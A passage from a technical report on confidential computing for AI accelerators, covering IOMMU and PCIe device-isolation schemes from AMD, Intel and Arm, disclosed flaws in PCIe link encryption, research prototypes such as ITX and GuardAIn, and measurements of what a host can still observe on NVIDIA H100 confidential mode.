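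The Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 did not support using the IOMMU to restrict DMA, and FreeBSD and most Linux distributions left it off by default. macOS turned it on but did not separate devices from one another, so the fake card could read display contents and keystrokes from a USB keyboard.

The attacks worked even with the IOMMU on. Network drivers have to share packet buffers with the card, and on some systems the same pages also held kernel data, including pointers to code. The team could overwrite a pointer and run programs as the administrator on macOS and FreeBSD. On Linux, the card bypassed the IOMMU by marking its requests as already translated, which is the ATS weakness.

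Apple fixed the specific flaw that had given the team administrator access. Microsoft added IOMMU protection for Thunderbolt devices in Windows 10 version 1803, though the protection required firmware support. Intel's patches in Linux 5.0 enabled the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and blocked ATS for untrusted external devices. These changes help protect a trustworthy operating system from a malicious device, but they don't restrict a malicious operating system, because the operating system still writes the IOMMU's tables.

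### Adding an ownership check

A confidential VM needs protection from the software that writes those tables, so CPU makers add a check on who owns each page.

AMD tracks memory ownership in the reverse map table, which holds security settings for every page of memory in the system, including whether the page belongs to the hypervisor or to a particular VM (AMD, 2023). Both the CPU and the IOMMU check the table when they translate an address.

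Suppose a confidential VM now takes physical page 0x8A2F3000 as private memory. The hypervisor can still add an entry for that page to the GPU's table, and the IOMMU will still translate the address. But the IOMMU then looks up the page in the reverse map table, which shows that the page belongs to the VM. AMD's IOMMU treats any request from an ordinary device as if the host's software had made it, so it blocks the access.

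The hypervisor still has to allocate memory, so it must be able to change who owns a page. AMD guards against misuse with a "validated" bit, which the VM sets when it starts using a page. If the hypervisor changes the page's ownership entry, the hardware clears the bit, and the hypervisor cannot set it again. The VM's next access to the page then causes an exception, so the hypervisor can take a page away but cannot secretly swap it for another.

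Intel's TDX divides a VM's memory into shared and private parts. The TDX module, software that runs in a protected CPU mode, controls the page tables for the private part. The basic design treats every PCIe device as untrusted and keeps it out of private memory, according to Intel's TDX Connect specification (2025).

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) assigns each page-sized block of memory to one of four "worlds". The normal world contains the hypervisor and ordinary software, and the realm world contains confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. The secure world is for the platform vendor's services, and the root world is for the most privileged firmware, the monitor. Both the CPU and Arm's version of the IOMMU check a granule protection table, which only the monitor can write, according to *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026). A chart in Arm slides (Miller, 2024)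 shows that normal-world software can access only normal memory, while a realm can access both realm and normal memory. A realm can therefore share a buffer with the host without exposing its private pages.

Arm's granule protection table records which world a page belongs to but not which VM. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) uses page tables to separate realms, which are Arm's protected VMs. A mistake in those page tables could expose one customer's VM to another customer even if the granule protection table worked perfectly. AMD's table records which VM a page belongs to, so the hardware itself distinguishes between VMs.

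All three designs depend on the host being unable to disable the check, and researchers have attacked exactly that point on shipped CPUs.

### The need for a staging buffer

These ownership checks also keep a GPU that the VM uses out of the VM's private memory, because the hardware cannot distinguish it from a GPU that the hypervisor has programmed to steal data. The GPU can reach only the VM's shared pages, which the host can also read.

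This is why the VM has to encrypt its data before placing it in the staging buffer, and the H100's copy engines have to decrypt it. Each transfer requires an extra copy and, in this design, encryption or decryption by the CPU.

The ownership tables also cover only the host's side, so the GPU still needs its own firewalls to protect the decrypted data.

### Letting a device into the trust boundary

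A newer scheme lets the VM decide that it trusts a particular device, after which the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. It combines three standards:

- *SPDM*, which the H100 already uses, authenticates the device and sets up the secure session.
- *Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE)* encrypts PCIe packets and detects changes to them.
- *The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP)* controls when a device may join a VM and what the host may change while it belongs to that VM.

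The host and the device each have a security manager. The host's manager must be outside the hypervisor's control. AMD implements it as firmware on a separate coprocessor, while Intel and Arm implement it as software in a protected mode of the main CPU. The two managers exchange SPDM messages through a mailbox that the hypervisor operates, but the messages are encrypted once the session is running.

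The managers use this session to set up the IDE keys. IDE can encrypt a single hop between neighbouring ports, or a whole path that may cross several switches. Intel chose the whole path so that customers wouldn't have to trust the switches. Only the device and the root port, where the PCIe network joins the CPU, have the keys. Hardware at each end encrypts the traffic, so the VM no longer has to encrypt each transfer in software.

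TDISP governs a *device interface*, which may be an entire device or one of several virtual devices that it presents. Each interface is always in one of four states:

- *Unlocked:* The hypervisor can configure the interface freely. A VM may use it as an ordinary, untrusted device but should not give it secrets.
- *Locked:* The settings that affect security can no longer change without detection. The device either makes them read-only or enters the error state if the hypervisor alters them. It cannot perform DMA yet.
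- *Run:* The VM has accepted the device, and the two can use each other's private memory. The settings stay locked.
- *Error:* The device has detected a fault or a forbidden change, such as a new BAR address. It must not reveal the VM's data.

The locked state prevents the hypervisor from showing the VM a safe configuration and changing it after the check. While the settings are locked, the VM examines the device's certificates, measurements of its firmware and a report on the interface. The hypervisor decides where the device's registers appear in the VM's address space, and it might put the register windows in the wrong order, leave gaps or connect one of them to a different device. The VM can detect this by comparing the layout with the report before using it.

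The hypervisor also delivers these documents to the VM. On Intel's platform, the TDX module keeps a hash of each one. The VM hashes its copy and has the module compare the two hashes, so the hypervisor cannot substitute a different document. But the measurements may be old, because the hypervisor can collect them once, when it connects the device, and give them to every later VM. A VM can request current measurements by including a fresh random number, as the H100's verifier does.

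The June 2025 version of Intel's specification still contained a drafting note that made the tenant responsible for attestation, followed by "or is it VMM?", meaning the hypervisor. If the customer distrusts the host, only the tenant can have that responsibility.

Once the VM accepts the device, AMD's design maps the device's registers as the VM's private memory. The CPU then checks each access to those BAR addresses against the reverse map table and blocks the hypervisor. This protection is in addition to any firewall on the GPU, but it covers only the interface that the VM has accepted. If a device presents several virtual devices, the host's driver typically keeps control of the main one, and the device itself has to stop that driver from reaching the VMs' data inside the device.

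The hypervisor can remove the device from the VM at any time. This interrupts the job but should not expose the VM's data, because the device must erase that data before it returns to the unlocked state. Intel warns that a VM that requests a device's removal must confirm that the device is gone. If the hypervisor ignores the request and the VM reuses memory the device had access to, the device could still read or change it.

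TDISP requires the device to isolate the VM's data, but a device can pass through every TDISP state correctly and still have a flawed internal firewall. The customer relies on the manufacturer to make that firewall work, as with NVIDIA's existing mode.

### Three versions of the host side

AMD's implementation is SEV-TIO, Intel's is TDX Connect, and Arm's is Realm Management Extension Device Assignment (RME-DA). They differ mainly in how the IOMMU recognises a device that a VM has accepted.

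| | AMD SEV-TIO | Intel TDX Connect | Arm RME-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's security manager | Firmware on the AMD Secure Processor | TDX module | Realm Management Monitor |
| Device settings closed to the hypervisor | Secure Device Table | Trusted DMA tables | Realm stream table |
| Further check on the address | Reverse map table | The VM's private page tables | Granule protection table |

In AMD's design, the Secure Device Table links each accepted device to its VM. If the GPU in the earlier example now requests page 0x8A2F3000, the IOMMU finds the GPU in this table and treats the request as coming from the VM. The reverse map table shows that the VM owns the page, so the access succeeds. The hypervisor cannot write to the Secure Device Table, although it still controls the ordinary device table.

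In Intel's design, a device in the run state sets a bit in each encrypted packet to mark it as a trusted request. The root port decrypts and authenticates the packet, and the IOMMU handles the request using a separate set of tables that only the TDX module can write. Those tables lead to the same private page tables that the CPU uses, so the hypervisor can't give the device a different view of the VM's memory. Unmarked requests go through the hypervisor's tables and cannot reach private memory.

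When the hypervisor turns on TDX Connect for a group of PCIe ports, it gives up write access to certain IOMMU and root port registers. It can turn the feature off only after removing every accepted device from its VM.

Intel and Arm both deal with the ATS weakness that Thunderclap exploited. Intel may allow ATS for devices built into the processor but refuse it for external ones, which would include a GPU card, unless the platform has a suitable access control. Arm adds a structure that stops a device from using a cached translation to reach memory outside its realm.

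### DMA between devices

A network card's request to read GPU memory may bypass the IOMMU, because if both devices are connected to the same PCIe switch, the switch can send the request directly to the GPU. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) makes the switch send such requests to the root port first, where the IOMMU can check them. The host ordinarily configures both ACS and the IOMMU, so they can keep two customers' devices apart but cannot stop a privileged host from connecting a network card to someone else's GPU.

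The last barrier is therefore the GPU's own PCIe firewall. On an H100 in confidential mode, this firewall blocks the card's request even if an IOMMU has allowed it.

TDISP allows direct transfers between trusted devices. It includes a request to set up an encrypted stream from one device to the other, so that the receiver can distinguish an accepted device from any other on the bus. A VM would need to trust both its network card and its GPU before the card could read the GPU's memory. Intel's specification focuses on the simpler case, in which a device sends its DMA requests to the host over its main encrypted stream.

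None of these PCIe mechanisms governs NVLink.

### Flaws in the link encryption standard

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification. Four Intel employees had found them. None breaks the encryption itself, but each could lead a receiver to accept genuine data at the wrong time or in the wrong place. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes all three to insufficient guidance in the standard:

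- *Reordering (CVE-2025-9612):* An attacker may be able to replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, so the receiver uses old data.
- *Late replies (CVE-2025-9613):* A device puts a tag on each read request so that it can recognise the reply. If a request times out and the device reuses its tag, a reply may reach the wrong security context.
- *Leftover writes (CVE-2025-9614):* When a device moves from one VM to another, writes from the first may still be in transit. If the hardware does not clear them or change the keys properly, they can take effect in the second VM's context.

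The leftover-write flaw is most directly relevant to rented accelerators, which pass from one customer to the next. The Hacker News (2025) quotes PCI-SIG as warning that all three flaws may expose systems to an adversary who can "breach isolation between trusted execution environments".

The official severity is low, at 3.0 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 1.8 on a newer one. This is partly because an attacker needs physical access or high privileges, but that requirement offers little protection here because a privileged host already meets it. Intel's advisory (2025) describes the attacker as privileged system software. The low score is better justified by Intel's ratings of the attack as highly complex and its effects on confidentiality and integrity as limited.

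PCI-SIG responded with a draft change to the standard, called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) that the change would be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and that manufacturers could also apply it to existing 5.x systems. It expected both firmware and hardware updates. It also noted that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack themselves, because IDE works at a lower level.

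CERT/CC lists Intel and AMD as affected by the flaws and NVIDIA as not affected. It gives no reason for NVIDIA's status and lists Arm, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as unknown. Intel's affected products are certain Xeon 6 processors, and AMD said its EPYC 9005 series might be affected. NVIDIA's staged transfers should be less exposed because they carry their own authentication tags and counters and do not rely on IDE to detect old data.

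### Hardware and Linux support in 2026

In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6* (2025), AnandP announced support on many Xeon 6 processors but expected the operating systems and devices to be ready only later that year. AnandP added that NVIDIA planned to support direct trusted DMA on Blackwell and that Microsoft would offer TDX Connect in future Azure machines. In December, Intel's advisory still described the first production release, with version 2.1 of the TDX module, as upcoming.

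Linux developers are building a common framework for the three CPU designs. In a patch series for AMD, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases:

1. Encrypt the PCIe link, using only the host.
2. Lock the device and let the VM accept it.
3. Enable private DMA and register access.
4. Add device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

AMD's link encryption was the first part to reach the main Linux kernel. Torvalds merged it for version 6.19 on 6 December 2025, along with only a skeleton of the TDISP code. According to the pull request, *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, an ordinary Linux driver could have set the keys, but the host's security manager does so in order that a confidential VM can later ask it, "can you certify this device?" Link encryption protects data from a probe on the bus, but without other protections the host can still read the data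 at the end of the link.

Kardashevskiy posted patches for the second phase in February 2026. Intel's work was at an earlier stage. In March, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed link encryption for TDX Connect and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". By May, a basic component for managing the TDX module, from *Introduce a "tdx_host" device* (Gao, 2026), had been accepted into a development branch.

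Arm's specifications were still changing while developers wrote code for them. Arm first published its system architecture for realms in 2021, added requirements for device assignment in 2023 and extended the scheme to coherent devices in December 2025. The device-assignment code in Arm's reference firmware, *Realm Management Monitor*, follows an alpha version of one specification. The Linux patches in *coco/TSM*, which K.V posted in April 2026 as a request for comments, follow a beta version of a later specification. Mordaunt wrote in July that the Linux work was still under way.

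Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel would drop SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of an application, and concentrate on TDX. Its headline lists trusted I/O among the additions.

Cloud providers can run patches in their own kernels before the main Linux project accepts them, so these dates do not show what any one provider offers. A customer can find out by checking from inside the VM whether the GPU's interface has reached the run state. If it has not, data must still go through a staging buffer.

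## Research prototypes: can an accelerator protect itself without a trusted CPU?

NVIDIA's confidential mode and the TDISP schemes all need a CPU that can keep a VM private from its hypervisor. To reduce that dependence, researchers have tried to move more of the protection into the accelerator, and a few have removed the CPU from the trusted computing base.

### What the survey of 51 designs found

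Wang and colleagues sorted their 51 designs by the location of the component that controls the protection:

- *Host-type* designs (16) control it from privileged software or firmware on the CPU.
- *Accelerator-type* designs (31) control it from the accelerator, its circuit board or a separate device on the bus. NVIDIA's H100 is in this group.
- *Mixed* designs (4) divide the work. Three of them are the TDISP schemes from AMD, Intel and Arm.

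The choice mostly depends on whether the accelerator is separate from the CPU or integrated with it. Of the 34 designs for separate accelerators, 26 are accelerator-type. Of the 17 for integrated accelerators, 11 are host-type, because the CPU's existing memory protection can cover the accelerator too.

An accelerator-type design may still depend on the CPU. Across all three groups, 42 of the 51 designs rely on a CPU TEE. Of the other nine, only HETEE, ITX, GuardAIn and ShEF (which protects reprogrammable chips called FPGAs) have an attestation module in the survey's comparison. With neither a trusted CPU nor attestation, a remote customer cannot tell which chip or firmware will receive the key to the weights, so very few of these designs could do without a trusted CPU.

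Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a CPU TEE is not strictly necessary for access control. A driver can allocate memory and queue work without reading the contents, so it can handle encrypted data as long as the accelerator enforces the access rules. They are more sceptical of designs that depend on CPU firmware alone, because the hardware this firmware controls often offers only coarse permissions. Arm's granule protection table, for example, cannot make a page read-only.

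By the survey's count, 30 designs are exposed to physical attacks because they leave some memory or a link unencrypted. Adding encryption can slow an accelerator substantially if the designer copies a CPU's scheme. CPUs keep a counter and an authentication tag for each 64-byte block, but accelerators read kilobytes or megabytes at a time, so they would have to fetch many counters and tags for each read. Wang and colleagues simulated an NPU running language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, with mismatched encryption on the CPU and the accelerator. The mismatch added 48 to 73% to the time before the first token and 40 to 45% to the time to generate later ones. These figures depend on assumed encryption delays, so they show the penalty for a poor match and not the slowdown in any actual product.

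Attestation is rarer still in the underlying hardware. Of the 44 accelerators that the surveyed designs used, 34 had no support for it.

The survey's figures on code size are the best argument for leaving out the CPU. NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver has 1.4 million lines, of which only 9,612 deal with confidential computing, and AMD's GPU driver in Linux has 5 million. A design that protects the driver by putting it inside a confidential VM has to trust the whole driver, along with the VM's operating system. NVIDIA's driver alone is about 40 times as large as Intel's TDX module, which protects the VM from the outside and has about 35,000 lines. A flaw anywhere in a kernel driver can expose the whole VM, although line counts are a crude measure of risk.

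### Graviton and HIX: a smaller trusted part on the CPU

In Graviton, Volos and colleagues moved control of the GPU's page tables from the host's driver to the command processor, the unit on the GPU that reads the host's commands. The driver can still request memory, but the command processor checks who owns each page before it changes a mapping.

Graviton also divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the first as usual. It can allocate space in the second but cannot access it through the BARs. The third is only for the command processor, which keeps its ownership records there.

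The customer still needs a trusted program on the CPU to set up the session and encrypt the data. Graviton puts this program in an SGX enclave, a protected part of an application, and leaves the driver, operating system and hypervisor outside it. Volos and colleagues tested Graviton on ordinary NVIDIA cards, emulating the new hardware, and measured an overhead of 17 to 33%, mainly from encrypting traffic.

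HIX leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the CPU. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) puts the GPU driver in an SGX enclave. It proposes new SGX instructions and changes to the CPU's memory management unit and PCIe hardware so that only this enclave can reach the GPU's registers and memory. In tests with emulated CPU changes and a real GPU, the overhead averaged 26.8%. HIX works with existing GPUs but gives them no defences of their own. Wang and colleagues list it among the designs that leave the PCIe link and the GPU's memory open to a physical attacker.

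Neither design hides how long each computation takes. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticised the early proposals for GPU TEEs for this and demonstrated an attack that classified images from the timing of GPU programs, without access to the images.

Hardware changes also take years to reach data centres. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave this as their reason for building Honeycomb, which uses existing AMD hardware and analyses GPU programs before they run. This approach requires more privileged software on the CPU, about 22,000 lines according to the survey. Another problem with Graviton and HIX is that both were built around SGX, which Intel plans to drop.

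### ITX: an untrusted host and new silicon

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team mainly from Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore added IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) to Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI accelerator. The team assumed that the attacker controls all the host's software and has physical access to the host.

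The IPU suits this purpose unusually well. It has about 900 MB of on-chip memory spread across 1,472 small cores, and a compiler schedules each core's work and data movement in advance. The host only has to supply the program and data, so it has fewer opportunities to interfere than a GPU's host, whose driver directs the computation while it runs.

ITX adds three main pieces of hardware:

- A *trusted mode* blocks the host from the IPU's memory and configuration registers. The only way out of this mode is a reset, which erases the memory and keys.
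- The *Confidential Compute Unit (CCU)* is a separate microcontroller that serves as the root of trust. It generates its own secret the first time it starts, so not even the manufacturer knows it. It also signs attestation reports and receives the customers' keys.
- *Encryption engines* between the PCIe connection and the cores handle 32 GB per second in total, the full speed of the link.

With no trusted CPU, the customers must do more of the preparation themselves. The model's developer compiles the training program on a trusted machine and encrypts it before upload. The data's owners encrypt their data on their own machines. The CCU then puts the IPU into trusted mode, erases its memory and signs a report covering its settings, the job and the identities of everyone involved. Each party checks the report, encrypts its keys and sends them to the CCU. The parties can then go offline. The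 IPU decrypts the program and data as it reads them, and at the end it encrypts the trained model for the recipients named in the job.

The host could still try to deliver genuine blocks in the wrong order. Each block therefore has its own IV, which the code on the IPU checks against the IV it expected.

ITX has the best hardware evidence of the designs without a trusted CPU, because the GC200 IPU was manufactured with its extensions. The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to its cores. Vaswani and colleagues trained three small image classifiers on a development board and measured overheads from 58% for the smallest to 3% for the largest. Encryption during the run caused only 4% of the extra time. Nearly all the rest came from setting up and closing the session, which would matter little in training that lasts for days. Protected training on the IPU was 13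 to 17 times as fast as training in a confidential VM on a 48-core AMD server.

The prototype used only one of the board's two IPUs, could not securely resume an interrupted job and did not check the hash of the decrypted program. More seriously, the wires between the CCU and the IPU were unprotected, so someone who tapped them could take the keys. Links between IPUs were also unencrypted. So although the design can keep out a privileged host, the prototype could not keep out an owner who probed the wiring. Vaswani and colleagues propose to fix this by moving the CCU onto the IPU chip and encrypting the links. They exclude attacks that use power measurements or physical probes on the IPU, and the host can still observe the number and size of the data batches.

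### GuardAIn: one question to a private model

In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues aimed to protect language models without designing a new chip. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU with 32 GB of memory that the host normally maps into its own address space. GuardAIn leaves this mapping in place while the host loads encrypted data, then removes it before decrypting anything.

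Suppose a hospital wants to send a question to a software company's private model, which runs on a cloud provider's NPU. The hospital and the company do not trust each other, and neither trusts the cloud provider.

1. *Agreeing on keys.* The hospital and the company each carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the NPU, using the host to pass messages. The NPU derives its session keys from a root key fused into the chip and sends a signed record of its firmware version. Each party ends up with a separate key that it shares only with the NPU.
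2. *Encrypting the code and data.* The company encrypts the weights and the model's operators, the small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication. The hospital's browser converts the question into tokens and encrypts them. The code that will decrypt all this is part of the NPU's firmware.
3. *Loading.* The host copies the encrypted model and question into the NPU's memory, writes a list of tasks and tells the NPU to start.
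4. *Locking.* The NPU removes the mappings that let the host reach the model, the question and the working memory. If this fails, the job stops.
5. *Checking and decrypting.* The NPU checks the task list and the operators, then decrypts the weights and the question.
6. *Running the model.* The host has no access to the memory while the NPU computes the answer.
7. *Returning the answer.* The NPU encrypts the answer with the hospital's key, and only then gives the host access to it.
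8. *Clearing up.* The NPU overwrites the question with zeros before unlocking that memory. The decrypted weights stay locked, ready for the next question.

The translation unit that controls these mappings is inside the NPU, so the host cannot simply restore them. But the host still chooses where data goes and which tasks run, and it could misuse both powers without reading the locked memory.

The untrusted host could, for instance, tell the NPU to store the answer in the same memory as the weights, so that unlocking the answer would also unlock the weights. GuardAIn's memory manager prevents this by rejecting any allocation that overlaps an existing one.

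The host could also insert a task that copies some of the weights into the answer. Encrypting individual commands does not stop this if the host can still choose their order. Vaswani and colleagues found this weakness in GuardNN, an earlier design that also did not rely on a trusted CPU.

GuardAIn checks the whole sequence of operators. Suppose the model has three operators, which the host loads at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30. The company has already calculated an authentication tag for the three operators in the right order and sent it to the hospital. The host sends the hospital the three addresses, and the hospital uses its own key to make tags for both the addresses and the company's sequence tag. The NPU then checks that the addresses in the task list match those the hospital tagged, and that the operators stored there match the company's sequence. If the host adds, removes or reorders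 a task, one of these checks fails.

This scheme covers the operators' starting addresses. The host's software also fills in the addresses of the data each task will use, and Dhar and colleagues describe no equivalent check for those. Their security analysis is informal, so the data addresses would be a natural place for an outside team to start a review.

On the 910A, once a model was loaded, the protection generally slowed versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1%. GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, ran about 16% slower on a 50-token input but less than 1% slower on 2,000 tokens, because computation grows faster than the amount of text to decrypt. The protection slowed loading more. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71% longer to load, though this added only about 0.17 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, changing the memory mappings alone took about seven seconds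 with ordinary 4 KiB pages, but would take far less time with 1 GiB pages.

GuardAIn serves one customer at a time on one NPU. The host needs the model's structure to build the task list, so GuardAIn reveals it to the host, although the company can disguise the layer names. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, denial of service and faulty operators that leak the model by mistake.

### A guard in front of an unmodified accelerator

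Many accelerators already in use lack ITX's hardware, and outsiders cannot modify their firmware. A third approach puts a separate security controller between the accelerator and the rest of the system. The controller decrypts incoming data, encrypts the results and blocks unauthorised requests.

Since the accelerator has no protection of its own, anyone who can reach the cable between it and the controller can bypass the controller. HETEE (2020) therefore encloses the controller, GPUs and several "proxy" computers in a tamper-resistant box. The host outside is untrusted, but each GPU still needs a proxy computer to run its driver, so HETEE still depends on a trusted CPU inside the box. The controller checks the proxy's startup and reloads the proxy's operating system between jobs. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues object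 that the customer must trust the proxy's whole operating system. They also criticise HETEE's limit of one rack and its more than twofold overhead on GoogleNet, an image classifier.

The paper's own design uses one controller per rack instead of proxies. The controller and the unprotected accelerators sit in the same tamper-detecting container, and both reset if sensors detect tampering. The customer's main software runs in a confidential VM elsewhere, and the VM and the controller encrypt everything that passes between them. This protects old accelerators from a cloud provider with physical access, but every job needs at least one CPU TEE.

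Dhar and colleagues report overheads of 1.5 to 5% for AI, database and storage workloads, but they combined delays from separate parts instead of measuring a complete system. They produced a 0.46 mm² chip layout of the controller's data path but did not manufacture it, and they ran other parts on an FPGA, a simulator or real machines. Their AI tests used image classifiers on a small Ascend development kit because the larger NPU could not connect directly to an AMD confidential VM. They estimate one controller could serve up to 2,236 NPUs running a particular image model, but note that the available PCIe lanes would limit how many could be connected. They exclude side channels, denial of service, malicious circuits in the hardware and attacks in which the operating system gives a protected program false answers.

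The accelerator cannot attest to its own firmware, so the controller establishes that it is safe by cutting its power and relying on it to restart in its factory state. This is also a weakness, because if someone has replaced the firmware stored on the card, a restart might load the altered version.

ccAI (2025) applies a similar idea to the PCIe link of a single server. According to Wang and colleagues, its controller has its own root of trust and encryption engine but still depends on a CPU TEE. The ccAI team used it with several NVIDIA GPUs and with chips from Tenstorrent and Enflame. That range is the main advantage of an external controller, since 43 of the 51 surveyed designs support only one type of accelerator.

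The overheads of the main prototypes come from different workloads, so they do not show which design is fastest:

| Design | Trusted on the CPU side | Tested on | New hardware | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | SGX enclave | NVIDIA GPUs, with new features emulated | Changes to the GPU's command processor | 17–33% |
| HIX | SGX enclave containing the driver | Real GPU, with CPU changes emulated | Changes to the CPU and its PCIe hardware | 26.8% on average |
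| ITX | Nothing | Manufactured chip on a development board | Under 1% of the chip, plus the CCU | 3–58%, mostly setup |
| GuardAIn | Nothing | Existing NPU with modified firmware | None | Under 0.1% for most Llama tests, plus loading |
| Rack controller | Confidential VM | Chip layout, FPGA, simulation and real machines | Controller and sealed container in each rack | 1.5–5% |

### The case for and against leaving out the CPU

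An accelerator that doesn't rely on a trusted CPU gives an attacker fewer targets. In ITX and GuardAIn, the keys to the weights never enter the server's CPU, so an attack on AMD's or Intel's confidential VMs would not expose the keys. The customer also doesn't have to trust millions of lines of driver code or a second chip company. And the accelerator can work in any server, including one whose CPU has no protection features.

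These benefits depend on the accelerator being sound. Its firmware now has to manage keys, memory and the order of tasks, and there is no second barrier if it fails. No one has run attack experiments on ITX or GuardAIn like those on commercial systems, so the evidence for both still comes almost entirely from their designers.

The strongest objection to these designs is that AI services normally rely on ordinary host programs that work with plaintext. These programs may search documents, run tools, filter answers and combine requests from many users. If the host is untrusted, this work has to move to the customer's own machine or the accelerator. Developers also lose some freedom to change a program while it runs. ITX's main mode requires them to compile the whole job in advance, and GuardAIn needs the sequence of operators before it can check it. Dhar and colleagues criticize ITX for lacking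 interactive sessions and say that GuardAIn works with PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, without changes to existing code, but GuardAIn's training mode also needs a program compiled in advance.

They also object to the "extensive" hardware changes in ITX. The changes take up less than 1% of a chip, which hardly seems extensive, but a cloud provider cannot add them to accelerators it already owns, whereas a manufacturer can distribute new firmware for those. The dedicated hardware is much faster, however. GuardAIn's software encryption peaked at 6.1 GB per second. Links between Ascend NPUs run at 480 gigabits (60 GB) per second, so encrypting their traffic at full speed would take about ten times GuardAIn's peak throughput.

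Neither the 910A team nor the ITX team, whose prototype ran on a single IPU, has demonstrated a model split across several chips with an untrusted host. This is a serious limit because large models have to be divided among many accelerators. A 13-billion-parameter model already takes up 28 of the 910A's 32 GB.

For inference with many users, Vaswani and colleagues suggest bringing back a small trusted program on a CPU, possibly in another machine, to receive users' requests and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. An attacker who broke into that program could read the prompts, but the weights could still go straight from their owner to the accelerator under a separate key.

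## Measurements on shipped GPUs: what the host still sees, and what isolation costs

Unlike the research prototypes, NVIDIA's H100 is on sale, so outsiders can test its protection. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University looked for anything a privileged host can still read or change when confidential mode is on. Other teams have measured how much the mode slows AI work.

### How the IBM and Ohio State team tested the H100

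The team's server had eight H100s and two 84-core AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP. They tested two confidential VMs, each with a single H100. One VM used version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and the other used version 570.

The researchers controlled both the VM and its host, so they could compare what the driver sent with what an attacker would see. Inside the VM, they modified the open-source parts of the driver to record commands, transfers and the use of keys. From the hypervisor, they read the physical memory that held the shared buffers. CUDA's own part of the driver is closed-source, but it calls the public encryption library OpenSSL, so they substituted a version that recorded every call.

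With this method, the team could observe traffic entering and leaving the GPU, but not the closed firmware that handles it inside.

### The register scan

The host reaches the GPU's control registers through BAR0, a 16 MB window on the H100. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window in 4-byte steps, which takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and again with it on:

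| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% (the remainder) | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the BAR0 decoupler hides a great deal. The decoupler returns zero for a register it hides, but a zero does not prove that a register is protected, because the address may have no register behind it or the register may contain zero. The scan also tested only reads, so it would have missed any register that returns zero when read but still accepts writes.

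The 1,042 remaining values may be harmless status readings that the host needs to manage the card, but outsiders cannot tell without documentation. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each one does and why the host needs it.

### Six data paths between the CPU and the GPU

The team identified six paths that data takes between the confidential VM and the GPU:

| Path | Protected | Exposed to the host | The team's judgement |
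|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GSP, the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Headers, queue pointers and a table of memory addresses | Leaks information and may partly undermine integrity |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | How long each transfer takes | Possible timing leak |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | Low risk |
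| Unified memory | Most commands and signals encrypted; SEC2's commands signed | SEC2's commands, queue pointers and completion signals | Leaks information and may partly undermine integrity |
| Erasing freed memory | Commands signed but not encrypted | The commands and completion signals | Needs stronger protection |
| CUDA programs and data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, because the code is closed |

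Calls to the GSP exposed the most. The team decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the driver encrypts the body of each call but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes the number of queue slots the call uses, and when a call needs more than one slot, this number is enough to guess the type of call with high accuracy.

An attacker first has to find the queue in the VM's memory. This is easy because the driver keeps a table in shared memory that lists the addresses of all the queue's pages, and the table's first entry is its own address. The attacker can check each 4,096-byte page to see whether it begins with its own address. For the 64 GB VMs in the study, this takes about 17 million comparisons, which a modern CPU can do quickly.

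The host can also change the queue's read and write pointers. Gu and colleagues infer from the queue's layout that this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls, although the host cannot alter a call's contents without the key. They do not describe carrying out such an attack, so it is unclear how much damage it could do.

The *timing signal* came from 4,394 transfers that the team recorded over the lifetime of one VM, 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call requesting the transfer took up most of it, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The signal is weak because a host that times the calls can only tell large transfers from small ones, and only for the driver's own traffic with the GSP, not the bulk transfers that carry weights.

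The *unprotected completion signals* exist because SEC2, the security processor, can decrypt but not encrypt. When the driver frees memory, SEC2 overwrites it in chunks, signaling the driver after each chunk and again when the whole block is clear. A host that forged these signals might cause the driver to treat memory as erased when it was not. The old data would still be inside the protected region, so the host could not read it directly, but another program in the same VM might be able to.

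The most important path runs through CUDA, which handles the customer's weights, prompts and GPU programs, along with the settings and commands that start each program. Because CUDA's code is closed, the researchers could not confirm that it protects all of this data.

### The fixes, and how far the findings go

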